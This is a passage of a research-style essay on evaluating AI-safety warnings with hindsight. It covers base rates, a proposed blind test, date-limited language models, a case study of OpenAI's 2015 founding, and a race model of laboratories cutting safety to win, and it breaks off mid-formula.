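Dated documents show what people predicted without relying on memory, but someone still has to choose which documents to look at. After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it and rarely for those who predicted disasters that never happened. This can make a critic with no skill at prediction look prescient.

Suppose a field runs 50 safety projects and 10 of them backfire. One critic warns that all 50 will backfire, and another warns about only 12.

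| | Critic who always warns | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings given | 50 | 12 |
| Warnings that came true | 10 | 7 |
| Share that came true | 20% | 58% |
| Backfires missed | 0 | 3 |

If people remember only the warnings that came true, the critic who objected to every project has the better record, with all ten backfires predicted and none missed. But a planner would have learned nothing from that critic's objection to a project, since the chance of a backfire was still one in five. The selective critic was far more useful, despite missing three backfires.

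Many critics together can produce the same illusion even if none of them is indiscriminate. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin to decide whether to predict harm from each of five projects. Any given person has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about three of the 100 will have a perfect record. The chance that at least one will is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or 96%. Someone who later finds that person's old posts may mistake luck for forecasting skill.

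Searching an archive has much the same effect. If each of 200 old posts has a 1% chance of containing a remark that could pass as a warning of a particular harm, the chance of finding at least one is 87%. A grader who knows what happened will also read ambiguous remarks generously. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote of the American surprise at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". She added that the signal is obscure before the event and could mean several things.

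A retrospective test can correct for hindsight by counting the warnings that readers would otherwise forget. To judge a critic, researchers would read everything he or she predicted over a fixed period. For a particular case, they would search for warnings about harms that did not follow, using the same forums and the same effort as for warnings about harms that did. This is tedious, and the count will be incomplete because people delete posts and forget conversations. But AI safety has enough failed warnings to count, and even a rough count is better than assuming there were none.

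### A blind test

Counting failed warnings doesn't correct for hindsight bias in a grader who already knows the outcomes. To avoid that bias, researchers would need to test the methods on people who don't know them. Gallop's torpedo experiment partly did this, but it had no harmless plan for comparison. A fuller test could work as follows.

1. A panel chooses decisions by a written rule, agrees which ones backfired, and pairs each with a decision of similar date, size and ambition that did not.
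2. Other researchers build a dossier for each decision from documents dated before it. They follow a fixed recipe, such as the announcement, the budget and the ten most-read discussions from the preceding year.
3. An editor replaces the names of people and organisations and removes details that would identify them.
4. People who do not know the outcomes read the dossiers. A random draw decides whether they do a pre-mortem, make a sign estimate, answer objections from critics, or simply give an opinion.
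5. Scorers compare the answers with written descriptions of a harm and its mechanism.

The second step needs the fixed recipe because of Fischhoff's finding about relevance. A researcher who knew that a plan had backfired and could choose documents freely would tend to choose those that seemed, in hindsight, to point to trouble, and readers would then find the warning because the researcher had selected it for them.

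Scoring needs a similar precaution, because a harmless project has no real harm to compare the answers with. The panel could write an equally specific imaginary harm for each harmless project and not tell the scorers which harms were real, so that answers in both groups would have to meet the same standard to count as a flag.

Disguising the decisions is the weakest part of the test. Jurors can guess from a lawsuit that something went wrong, and readers may likewise suspect from a dossier that the decision turned out badly. The organisers can address that suspicion by telling readers, truthfully, that half of the projects did no harm. They will find it harder to keep readers from recognising a decision as famous as the founding of OpenAI. They could recruit specialists in a neighbouring field, such as nuclear policy, ask them at the end to guess the organisation, and analyse the results separately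 for those who guess correctly. But these specialists would know less about AI safety, so a poor result might reflect their ignorance more than a weakness in the method.

Suppose that the readers who do pre-mortems flag 9 of 12 backfires and 4 of 12 harmless projects. That looks like a clear success, but chance can produce it. If the method could not tell the two groups apart, its 13 flags would fall on the 24 dossiers at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that at least nine of them would land on backfires is

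[C(12,9)·C(12,4) + C(12,10)·C(12,3) + C(12,11)·C(12,2) + C(12,12)·C(12,1)] / C(24,13) = 124,224 / 2,496,144

or 5.0%. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. If we also count results that are equally lopsided in the wrong direction, the figure is 10%, which misses the usual 5% standard. With 8 backfires flagged instead of 9, even the one-sided figure is 11%, so the conclusion could depend on one disputed case.

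Pairing each harmless project with a particular backfire also changes the calculation, because only the pairs in which the method flagged one and not the other can distinguish a good method from a bad one. If there were five such pairs, all in the method's favour, the one-sided probability of a result at least that good by chance would be 3%. If there were eleven, split eight to three, it would be 11%. The totals of 9 and 4 fit either pattern, so the researchers would have to publish the results for each pair.

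A disappointing result would also be hard to interpret. Even if the method truly flagged 75% of backfires and a third of harmless projects, a test with 12 of each would reach the one-sided 5% level only about 60% of the time. Observing the same proportions among 24 of each (18 against 8) would lower the one-sided p-value to 0.4%. If the researchers tested three useless methods at the 5% level, they would also have up to about a 14% chance of seeing at least one apparent success.

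AI safety does not have 24 agreed backfires, and probably does not have 12. Many of the cases also involve the same few people and organisations, so a dozen decisions would provide less independent evidence than the calculation assumes. A serious test would have to borrow cases from other fields, such as public health or arms control, which would also make the dossiers harder to recognise.

If a method flagged 75% of the projects that backfire and 33% of those that don't, a flag would raise the probability that a project will backfire from 20% to 36%. That would be useful, because it would be a good reason to investigate the project further, though usually not to cancel it.

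### Language models that stop at a given date

A language model trained only on text from before a decision cannot know how the decision turned out. Researchers would not need to disguise the names in the dossiers they gave it, and they could run it on hundreds of them. Several groups have built such models, mostly to test methods of predicting share prices, where the use of later information is called lookahead bias.

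He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two families of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, using only text available at each model's cutoff date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added instruction-following versions, including one whose knowledge ends in 1999. *NoLBERT* (2025) restricts the training text to the years 1976 to 1995, excluding earlier text because it can also mislead a model. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s.

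*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful series of models for AI decisions. It has twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, a period that includes OpenAI's founding and the scaling results of 2020. Yan and colleagues trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, that a web crawler had collected by the end of that model's year. Because the cut-offs are annual, the 2015 model's training data may include reports of a decision made late that year. A careful researcher would therefore use the 2014 model and add information from the missing months to the dossier.

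Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. A model learns to follow instructions from sample questions and answers, which people or current models usually write. Yan and colleagues had a current model write the samples using only words from a source document of the right year, plus a list of connecting words. This keeps out later facts, but later judgments about which facts deserve a question may still get in, since a current model also helped select the documents.

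The effect of leakage depends on the model and the task. Yan and colleagues had models classify 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its cut-off, a one-standard-deviation rise in its rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the figure was 0.330. ChronoGPT showed no such gain, and He and colleagues judged the bias in their own share-price test to be modest. Leakage would probably be greater for a famous event in AI than for an obscure headline, because the event's consequences appear many times in a model's training data.

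Researchers could instead tell a much stronger current model to ignore everything after 2015. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which later knowledge affected predictions despite such instructions, much as it did with Fischhoff's students. Masking names and other identifying details reduces this leakage but, as with disguising a dossier, can also remove some of the meaning.

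The date-limited models are clean enough to be interesting but far too weak for this job. DatedGPT's models have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the versions that Yan and colleagues report score between 23.1% and 23.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. ChronoGPT and PIT, a larger date-limited series with 4 billion parameters, do no better. A model at that level can sort headlines, but its failure to foresee how a new laboratory would affect rival laboratories is not evidence that the effect was unforeseeable.

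Decisions that people have yet to make don't force a trade-off between a model's strength and its ignorance of the outcome, because even the best current model cannot have read about what hasn't happened. A funder could give the model a plan today, ask for a pre-mortem or a sign estimate, and store the dated answer unread until the result is clearer. Doing this for every plan over a certain size would also keep a record of false alarms. However, the funder might have to wait years, and people might still disagree about whether a plan had backfired.

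## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman made many of the founders' emails public, so this case relies less on memory than most. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to recruit many of the fifty or so best people in the field. Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff could earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

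Altman compared two futures, one in which Google built AGI first and one in which his own project did. That covers the first step of a sign estimate, which is to say what would happen without the plan. But he had asked only whether anyone could stop AI, and he did not mention a future in which both laboratories hurried. Even if nobody can stop AI, it may arrive sooner, or after less testing, because one more laboratory is trying to build it.

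Google worried the founders because it owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, had helped to alarm Musk. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* quotes a magazine profile in which Musk describes a Mars colony as a refuge from hostile AI and Hassabis replies that the AI would follow people there. In an email of February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wrote that ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, too late to count as evidence for the decision to found it. His guess is still the nearest thing to a sign estimate in the early emails, but it covers only the danger that the founders wanted to prevent, and they put no figure on the danger that they might create.

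In June 2015 Altman set out the plan in more detail. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology, and when it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would keep discussing which work to make public. Altman also wanted to get the project going before he released a letter about regulating AI. Musk answered, "Agree on all". In November Altman added a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

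On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments, said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and promised to share any patents with the world. The word "safely" has since disappeared from the announcement. Conn (2015) reproduced the press release that day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in that copy the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, also quoted it without "safely" six days after the launch, in *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog Slate Star Codex. Either he shortened it or the founders had already changed it.

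The evidence cut-off is 11 December, but the founders had committed themselves earlier. By 22 November Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, was sending job offers at $175,000 a year, and Musk had promised to cover any of the $1 billion that other donors did not provide. An objection would have been most useful in the summer or early autumn.

### What people think went wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the harshest critics of the launch. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021), a discussion on LessWrong, began with his claim on Twitter that the launch had done so much harm that nothing else OpenAI's founders had done mattered in comparison. He blamed it for ruining a "nascent spirit of cooperation". Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky also said he realised on the day OpenAI launched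 that humanity probably wasn't going to survive. He was recalling this years later, so it is weak evidence of what he expected at the time.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested three ways the founding might have done damage. Because of OpenAI, there were two world-leading laboratories to coordinate instead of one. Researchers also came to expect everyone to publish, which would put pressure on a laboratory that wanted to withhold a dangerous result. OpenAI had made its language-model research public, which drew in new companies and investors. The contributor allowed that other laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, in which case the founding might not have been so bad.

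The emails confirm part of this account. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. The following February, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months and "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. OpenAI was plainly racing, but the critics' argument also depends on DeepMind having moved faster or tested less because of OpenAI, which the founders' emails can't show.

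Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, published in August 2022, partially defended the company as it then stood, but did not discuss whether anyone should have founded it. Hilton worked at OpenAI, and Altman had reviewed a draft. Hilton denied that OpenAI was unaware of the dangers of a race. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. Critics replied that they had never thought OpenAI unaware of the danger, and objected that it was making the race worse anyway.

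Hilton conceded that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had led to more focus on such models and to something of a competitive spirit. He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this, and he thought it would have been "challenging, but not impossible, to foresee". Foreseeing the same effect in 2015 would have been harder, because OpenAI had already built the model by the time of the 2020 release, while anyone making the forecast in 2015 would have had to imagine the technology first.

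Hilton has since withdrawn much of this. In May 2024 he wrote that he had become less sure what OpenAI's leaders believed or cared about. In March 2026 he added that he no longer held many of the opinions in the post, and that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI, gave a more mixed verdict in the replies to Hilton. He thought OpenAI had sped up AI and had not adequately considered the harm, but also that people on LessWrong significantly overestimated the damage so far. He gave some weight to an argument common at OpenAI in its early days, that if researchers develop AI slowly, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so when they reach dangerous systems they can suddenly make them far larger. Christiano thought avoiding this was a real benefit, bigger than the loss of a few years' direct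 work by the then-small safety community. He thought other harms from speeding up AI were bigger still, such as leaving that community less time to grow.

Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, went further in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) and called OpenAI a net-positive influence. His main reason was that its products were helpful enough to attract the public and fallible enough to start a concrete discussion of the risks. If Critch is right, that benefit is a reason to judge the founding net positive, but it doesn't show foresight, because the founders were not planning consumer products in 2015.

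The trial did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### The warnings

The relevant old warnings are therefore those that predicted a race that would leave developers less time for safety. Critics blame this race partly on the existence of a second leading laboratory and partly on what that laboratory published, and a warning can get a different grade for how well it predicted each cause.

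The founding could have turned out well in two ways, neither of which was absurd in 2015. OpenAI and DeepMind might have built trust by sharing research and then slowed down together as they approached AGI. Or Google might have put DeepMind under heavy commercial pressure, and worried researchers might have been glad to have another laboratory to move to.

Alexander criticized openness. He imagined a race between a Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they are otherwise equal, Dr. Amoral wins, because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had always been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while the team is still testing, so the least careful person in the world determines how soon it runs.

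This argument assumes that there will be a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks or so, and that such a system is very difficult to control. Alexander granted that if progress was slow and control easy, OpenAI's approach made sense, because many people would have AIs of similar strength and nobody could use a monopoly to seize power. He then considered the dangers the founders might have in mind, from a Microsoft-style monopoly to a company that secretly became stronger than the government, and found none bad enough to justify a risk of extinction.

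The founders had considered a different objection, that someone might misuse what they released. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether a Dr. Evil could do so, Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that they were all discussing who would use a superhuman AI, when the harder problem was whether anybody could use one at all.

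In 2015, Alexander said almost the opposite of what people now say about competition. After talking to some people in the field, he had the impression that a race was already heating up and that careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation", perhaps a gamble to get some safety research done before those teams won. By 2023 he was writing that the founding had wrecked a plan to avoid a race by letting DeepMind go slowly. Anyone who read the later article first could easily think he had foreseen this in 2015.

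On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk a link to the essay. The first public copies of the email had the sender's name blacked out, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) has the unredacted court exhibit. Hassabis wrote that making AI open source would not magically solve the safety problem. He said there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He mentioned important considerations beyond those in the essay, but did not name them, and asked for counter-arguments.

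Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders six minutes later, and Sutskever replied to them within the hour. He fairly summarised the objection that, if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open release makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied only "Yup".

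This is a reasoned rebuttal, and it works if AI improves gradually, because the founders could then see dangerous results coming and stop publishing. It works much less well under the hard takeoff that Sutskever had just described, because there might be very little time between the last harmless result and the first dangerous one, and the earlier papers would still be public. The exhibit includes no reply to Hassabis, and nobody in it asks about his other considerations.

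Hassabis was also easy to discount. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was planning to "go to war" over OpenAI's staff. Yet his objection to openness wasn't obviously self-serving, since DeepMind could read whatever OpenAI published. An objection to competition would have seemed much more self-serving, because he would in effect have been asking OpenAI to leave the field to him. He probably knew better than any other critic how DeepMind would react to a rival, but he was also the person least likely to persuade the founders that starting one was a bad idea.

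Ben Hoffman described the competition mechanism in 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, the organization's existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind could stop and check its work if it had a comfortable lead. But if the two were close, each team might fear that the other would release something dangerous, and skip safety steps to get there first. The other team would see it rushing and have a reason to rush too.

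Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work had much to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI more than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined. Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk, and none would say, as their own opinion, that it had been a good idea as conceived. Most of them may have already agreed with him. But if they were typical, a founder who followed the 80,000 Hours stopping rule would have had to drop the project.

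Some OpenAI staff were soon making a similar argument against Musk. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Musk said he would pursue AGI elsewhere when he discussed his departure at a meeting in February 2018. Achiam said he told Musk that racing to build it was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. As Achiam remembered it, Musk wanted to move fast because someone else might get AGI and do the wrong thing with it, which is close to the reason OpenAI was founded. Achiam was recalling an eight-year-old argument as a witness for OpenAI, in which he has a stake worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU. His testimony is some evidence that people at the company understood the danger of racing by 2018, but not that they had applied the point to OpenAI itself.

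In August 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work was unintentionally increasing the risk, and whether the community had failed to debate this. He listed two arguments that it was: OpenAI did far more work on capabilities than on safety, and its results would inspire or frighten others into doing the same. He also listed two arguments against, that OpenAI had a first-rate safety team and that it restricted access to its models. One reply pointed out how hard the question was. OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, so if DeepMind would have failed to make AI safe and OpenAI went on to succeed, even DeepMind's founding would have reduced the risk.

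| Warning | Time after the launch | Grade for the second laboratory | Grade for open publication | Did the founders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 17 December 2015 | 6 days | 1 | 3 | Yes, through Hassabis; Sutskever wrote a rebuttal |
| Hassabis, 2 January 2016 | 22 days | 1 | 2 | Yes; the founders discussed it within the hour |
| Hoffman, 2017 | Over a year | 3 | 3 | No evidence that they did |
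| Shimi, August 2020 | 4 years and 8 months | 1 | 2 | No evidence that they did |

Alexander's score of 3 is generous because he imagined somebody downloading a nearly finished design, whereas OpenAI's papers helped its competitors over several years. Hassabis gets a 2 because he called the approach dangerous but asked for counter-arguments instead of urging a change. Shimi gave no verdict either.

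All four warnings came after the launch, so none of them counts as a flag for the founding itself. But if the founders had asked for criticism in September, they would very probably have heard the objection to openness. Alexander needed only six days to write his essay, and he drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had come out the year before and which Musk and Altman had both read. Asking would probably also have produced Sutskever's answer, since Altman was already planning in June to keep some work private. The founders might have promised less openness and gone ahead.

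Alexander would not have raised the objection to competition, because he thought the race had already begun. Hassabis might have, but telling him about the plan in September would have given DeepMind three months to outbid OpenAI for its staff, so it is hard to blame the founders for not consulting him. They could instead have asked researchers with no stake in either laboratory a narrower question, such as what DeepMind would do differently if it had a serious competitor.

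### A pre-mortem in November 2015

A pre-mortem would not have had this drawback, because the founders could have held it in private. Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever could have done one in the last week of November 2015, on the premise that their project had made the danger from AI worse. Their emails up to that point show some of what they were thinking about, but they also talked by phone and in person, so they may have considered more than they wrote down.

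Klein's usual wording, in which the project has simply failed, would almost certainly have led somebody to write that Google got there first. On 22 November Musk wanted to announce $1 billion instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. But anyone who fears losing a race will try to go faster, which is the harm critics now complain of. The changed premise might have led someone to write that Google had hurried because of them. Brockman seems the most likely to have done so, because in the same exchange he hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning, rather than any particular company. He had evidently noticed that rivalry was a problem, and the next question was whether a new laboratory would add to it. If he had written that question down, it would have been a grade 2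 warning. No email from 2015 contains it, so the grade is a guess about what Brockman would have written.

Even then, the founders would probably not have abandoned the project. More likely, they would have started with something like the promise in OpenAI's later charter to stop competing with a project that is close to AGI. That promise would have been easy to make and better than nothing, but it would have done little about the years of competitive hiring and spending that come before anyone is close.

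The founders would most easily have named the loss of nonprofit control, because at least two of them were already thinking about the conflict between money and mission. Musk told Altman on 20 November that the structure did not seem optimal, because paying people a nonprofit salary together with Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives. He thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Altman had tried in June, for much the same reason, to keep the researchers' financial rewards independent of what they built.

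The founders had not expected pressure from the cost of computing power. At the launch they thought they would spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion over the next few years, and in February 2016 Sutskever still believed that large computing clusters mattered less than ideas. Early in 2017, by OpenAI's account, its researchers realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders agreed they needed a for-profit company but fell out over who would run it. OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control, and that the others refused. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a year later.

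A warning in November 2015 that money would pull the project off course would therefore score 1, because the harm was right but the cause was wrong. A warning that the founders would fight over control would have come closer. That worry was plausible, since the proposed board was only Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. People still disagree about whether the nonprofit lost control. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in 2026 that the nonprofit still controls the company, and the jury decided the case without having to rule on that.

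The founders were less likely to predict that safety staff would leave. The launch announcement listed nine founding researchers and engineers but no safety team, and the main safeguard in the emails was the board's veto over dangerous releases. The founders did worry about losing people to better-paid jobs, but that worry would score at most a 1, because pay does not seem to be why Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020. Someone replying to Hilton attributed the split mostly to disagreements with OpenAI's leaders over safety. Hilton noted that none of the seven people on the main alignment team had gone to Anthropic and that four were still at OpenAI. He acknowledged that most of OpenAI's interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work internally, had stopped after the split.

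Anthropic became another leading laboratory, and in 2023 Musk started another competitor, xAI. Nobody could have named either company in 2015, but the founders could have anticipated such competitors from Altman's first email. He wanted to start a laboratory because he did not trust Google to build AGI first, and anyone who later distrusted OpenAI would have the same reason to start their own.

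## What a race model implied about adding a second laboratory

OpenAI's founders never estimated how a race with Google would change the danger from AI, although a way to do so already existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. In the model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, because each team skimps on safety to get ahead. The paper suggested encouraging teams to merge. A journal published it in 2016.

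That is a grade 2 warning from before OpenAI's launch, although it concerned laboratories in general. There is no evidence that the founders read it. But *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes from an online reading group, shows that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the same race. Altman had recommended Bostrom's book in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*.

### How the race works

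The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and μ.
- s is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, does not cause a disaster.
- μ is the largest possible capability. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, so a high μ means that talent matters more than recklessness.
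- e is enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's safe win, compared with a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the second team would overtake, so the leader chooses

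s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, the safety level rises to 0.8 if enmity is 0.5, and the leader can take every precaution if enmity is 0.2.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might draw gives the overall risk. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it as

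risk = 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] if μ is less than e, and

risk = 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, that is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%. For three teams, it is 1 − 1/2 + 1/32, or 53%. μ stays at 2 in the next table.

| Teams | Disaster risk, low enmity (e = 0.2) | Disaster risk, high enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 14% | 53% |
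| 4 | 18% | 61% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% |

The formula does not cover a single team, which has no rival and so no reason to give up any safety. The zeros in the first row understate the risk, since a laboratory with no competitors can still make a fatal mistake.

Adding teams raises the risk because the best two are then usually closer in talent, with an average gap of μ/(n + 1) for n teams. But the first rival adds by far the most risk, and a third team never adds more than about 11.5 percentage points, whatever the values of e and μ. The third team makes little difference when the outcome depends almost entirely on either recklessness or talent. In the first case, with μ at 0.1 and e at 1, it raises the risk only from 96.7% to 97.5%. When μ is 20 and talent matters most, the risk rises from 4.9% to 7.3%.

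The estimate depends heavily on how many serious competitors DeepMind already had. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) counts Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the leading AI developers. If all four were racing to build AGI, OpenAI was the fifth competitor and added about 6 points at high enmity. If DeepMind was alone, OpenAI added 42. Critics who blame OpenAI for starting the race need DeepMind to have been alone or nearly so. If a race was already under way, as it seemed to Alexander in 2015, OpenAI's effect was much smaller.

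### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a good reason to cut corners. With two teams, high enmity and μ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

At low enmity, however, secrecy can increase the risk. Two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 12% risk, against 10% if everything is public. Adding a third team lowers the risk under secrecy to 9%, because only weak teams take risks when they can't see their rivals, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

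In a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced much of the information effect to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They found that when luck also plays a part, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The race became more dangerous when they also allowed the loser's AI to cause a disaster. For OpenAI, these results mean that publishing research could have raised or lowered the risk just by showing DeepMind how far apart the two labs were.

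In March 2015, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had already questioned a more basic assumption, that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the model requires. He suggested in the reading group's notes on *Superintelligence* that customers might reward careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful at all. If he was right, the figures in the table are too high. Bostrom's 2017 paper gives an example in which safety and speed do conflict. A team in a close race may lose its lead if it spends six months fitting a control mechanism to an otherwise finished AI.

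### How bad Google's win had to be

The founders would have objected that these figures leave out the main reason for OpenAI. At the launch, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said AI should be freely available to everyone and not belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Avoiding a disaster would have met only half of the founders' aim if Google then controlled everything.

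We can add this to the estimate. Let m be how bad it would be for Google to build AGI safely and hold it alone, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. Suppose, as favourably to the founders as possible, that a safe win by anybody else does no harm. Without OpenAI, and with no other rival, DeepMind wins for certain and the expected loss is m. With OpenAI, the risk of disaster is R, and DeepMind wins half of the remaining cases, so the expected loss is

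R + (1 − R)m/2.

This is smaller than m only if m exceeds 2R/(1 + R). At high enmity R is 42%, so Google's win would have to be at least 59% as bad as a disaster. At low enmity the figure is 18%.

If another harmless laboratory was already racing DeepMind, OpenAI would add less risk but would also do less to stop Google, whose chance of winning would fall only from a half to a third. The thresholds then rise to 26% and 85%. A more hopeful founder might think, as Musk did, that two laboratories would make AI available to everybody and remove the monopoly. In that case m only has to exceed R, which is 10% or 42%. The model does not support that hope, because in it one team always wins outright.

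Enmity and m are closely related, since both compare a rival's win with a disaster. The low-enmity figures therefore suit founders who thought Google's win was 20% as bad as a disaster, provided that DeepMind felt much the same about them. OpenAI would just pass as a second laboratory, where the threshold is 18%, but fail as a third, where it is 26%. If μ were 1 instead of 2, the threshold for a second laboratory would rise to 31%, and OpenAI would fail there too. No founder in 2015 could have known μ well enough to choose between those answers.

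Founders who thought a Google win would be as bad as extinction would pass every version of the test, but that fear is also what makes the race so dangerous. If everyone else thought a Google win would be only 20% as bad as extinction, the founders would still see a clear case for a second laboratory. The rest of the world, facing the high-enmity race that the founders had started, would have to rate a Google win 59% as bad as extinction for the second laboratory to be worthwhile. As with the unilateralist's curse, the people most likely to act are those whose judgment differs most from everyone else's.

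The estimate might still have improved the plan. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied is a promise by AI companies to give much of any enormous profit to good causes, and it works in the model by reducing enmity. Suppose that every laboratory pledges half of its winnings, and regards the good causes' share as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to

(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625

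of its original level. Starting from high enmity, two laboratories with the pledge run a 28% risk, and three run 38%, which is less than the 42% for two without it. Altman's June plan, in which a foundation would own the technology for the good of the world, was a one-sided promise of this kind. It could have made DeepMind less afraid of losing, but only if DeepMind's leaders believed it. Asking them to make the same promise would have been worth trying before hiring began.

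### Would somebody else have done it?

Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, the risk added by founding OpenAI depends on whether DeepMind would have faced a second AGI laboratory without it. Suppose a rival would have appeared anyway with probability q, and OpenAI took its place. If founding OpenAI would add D points of risk when no other rival would have appeared, the expected increase is (1 − q)D. At high enmity, D is 42 points, so with q = 90% the expected increase is about 4 points.

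Raising q, even close to 100%, makes the plan less harmful on balance but never beneficial, because the harm and the benefit shrink by the same factor, 1 − q. The benefit shrinks because the other rival would also have broken Google's monopoly.

To reverse the sign, the founders have to be better than whoever they replace. If OpenAI would make a disaster g points less likely than the other rival would, the expected change in risk is

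(1 − q)D − qg,

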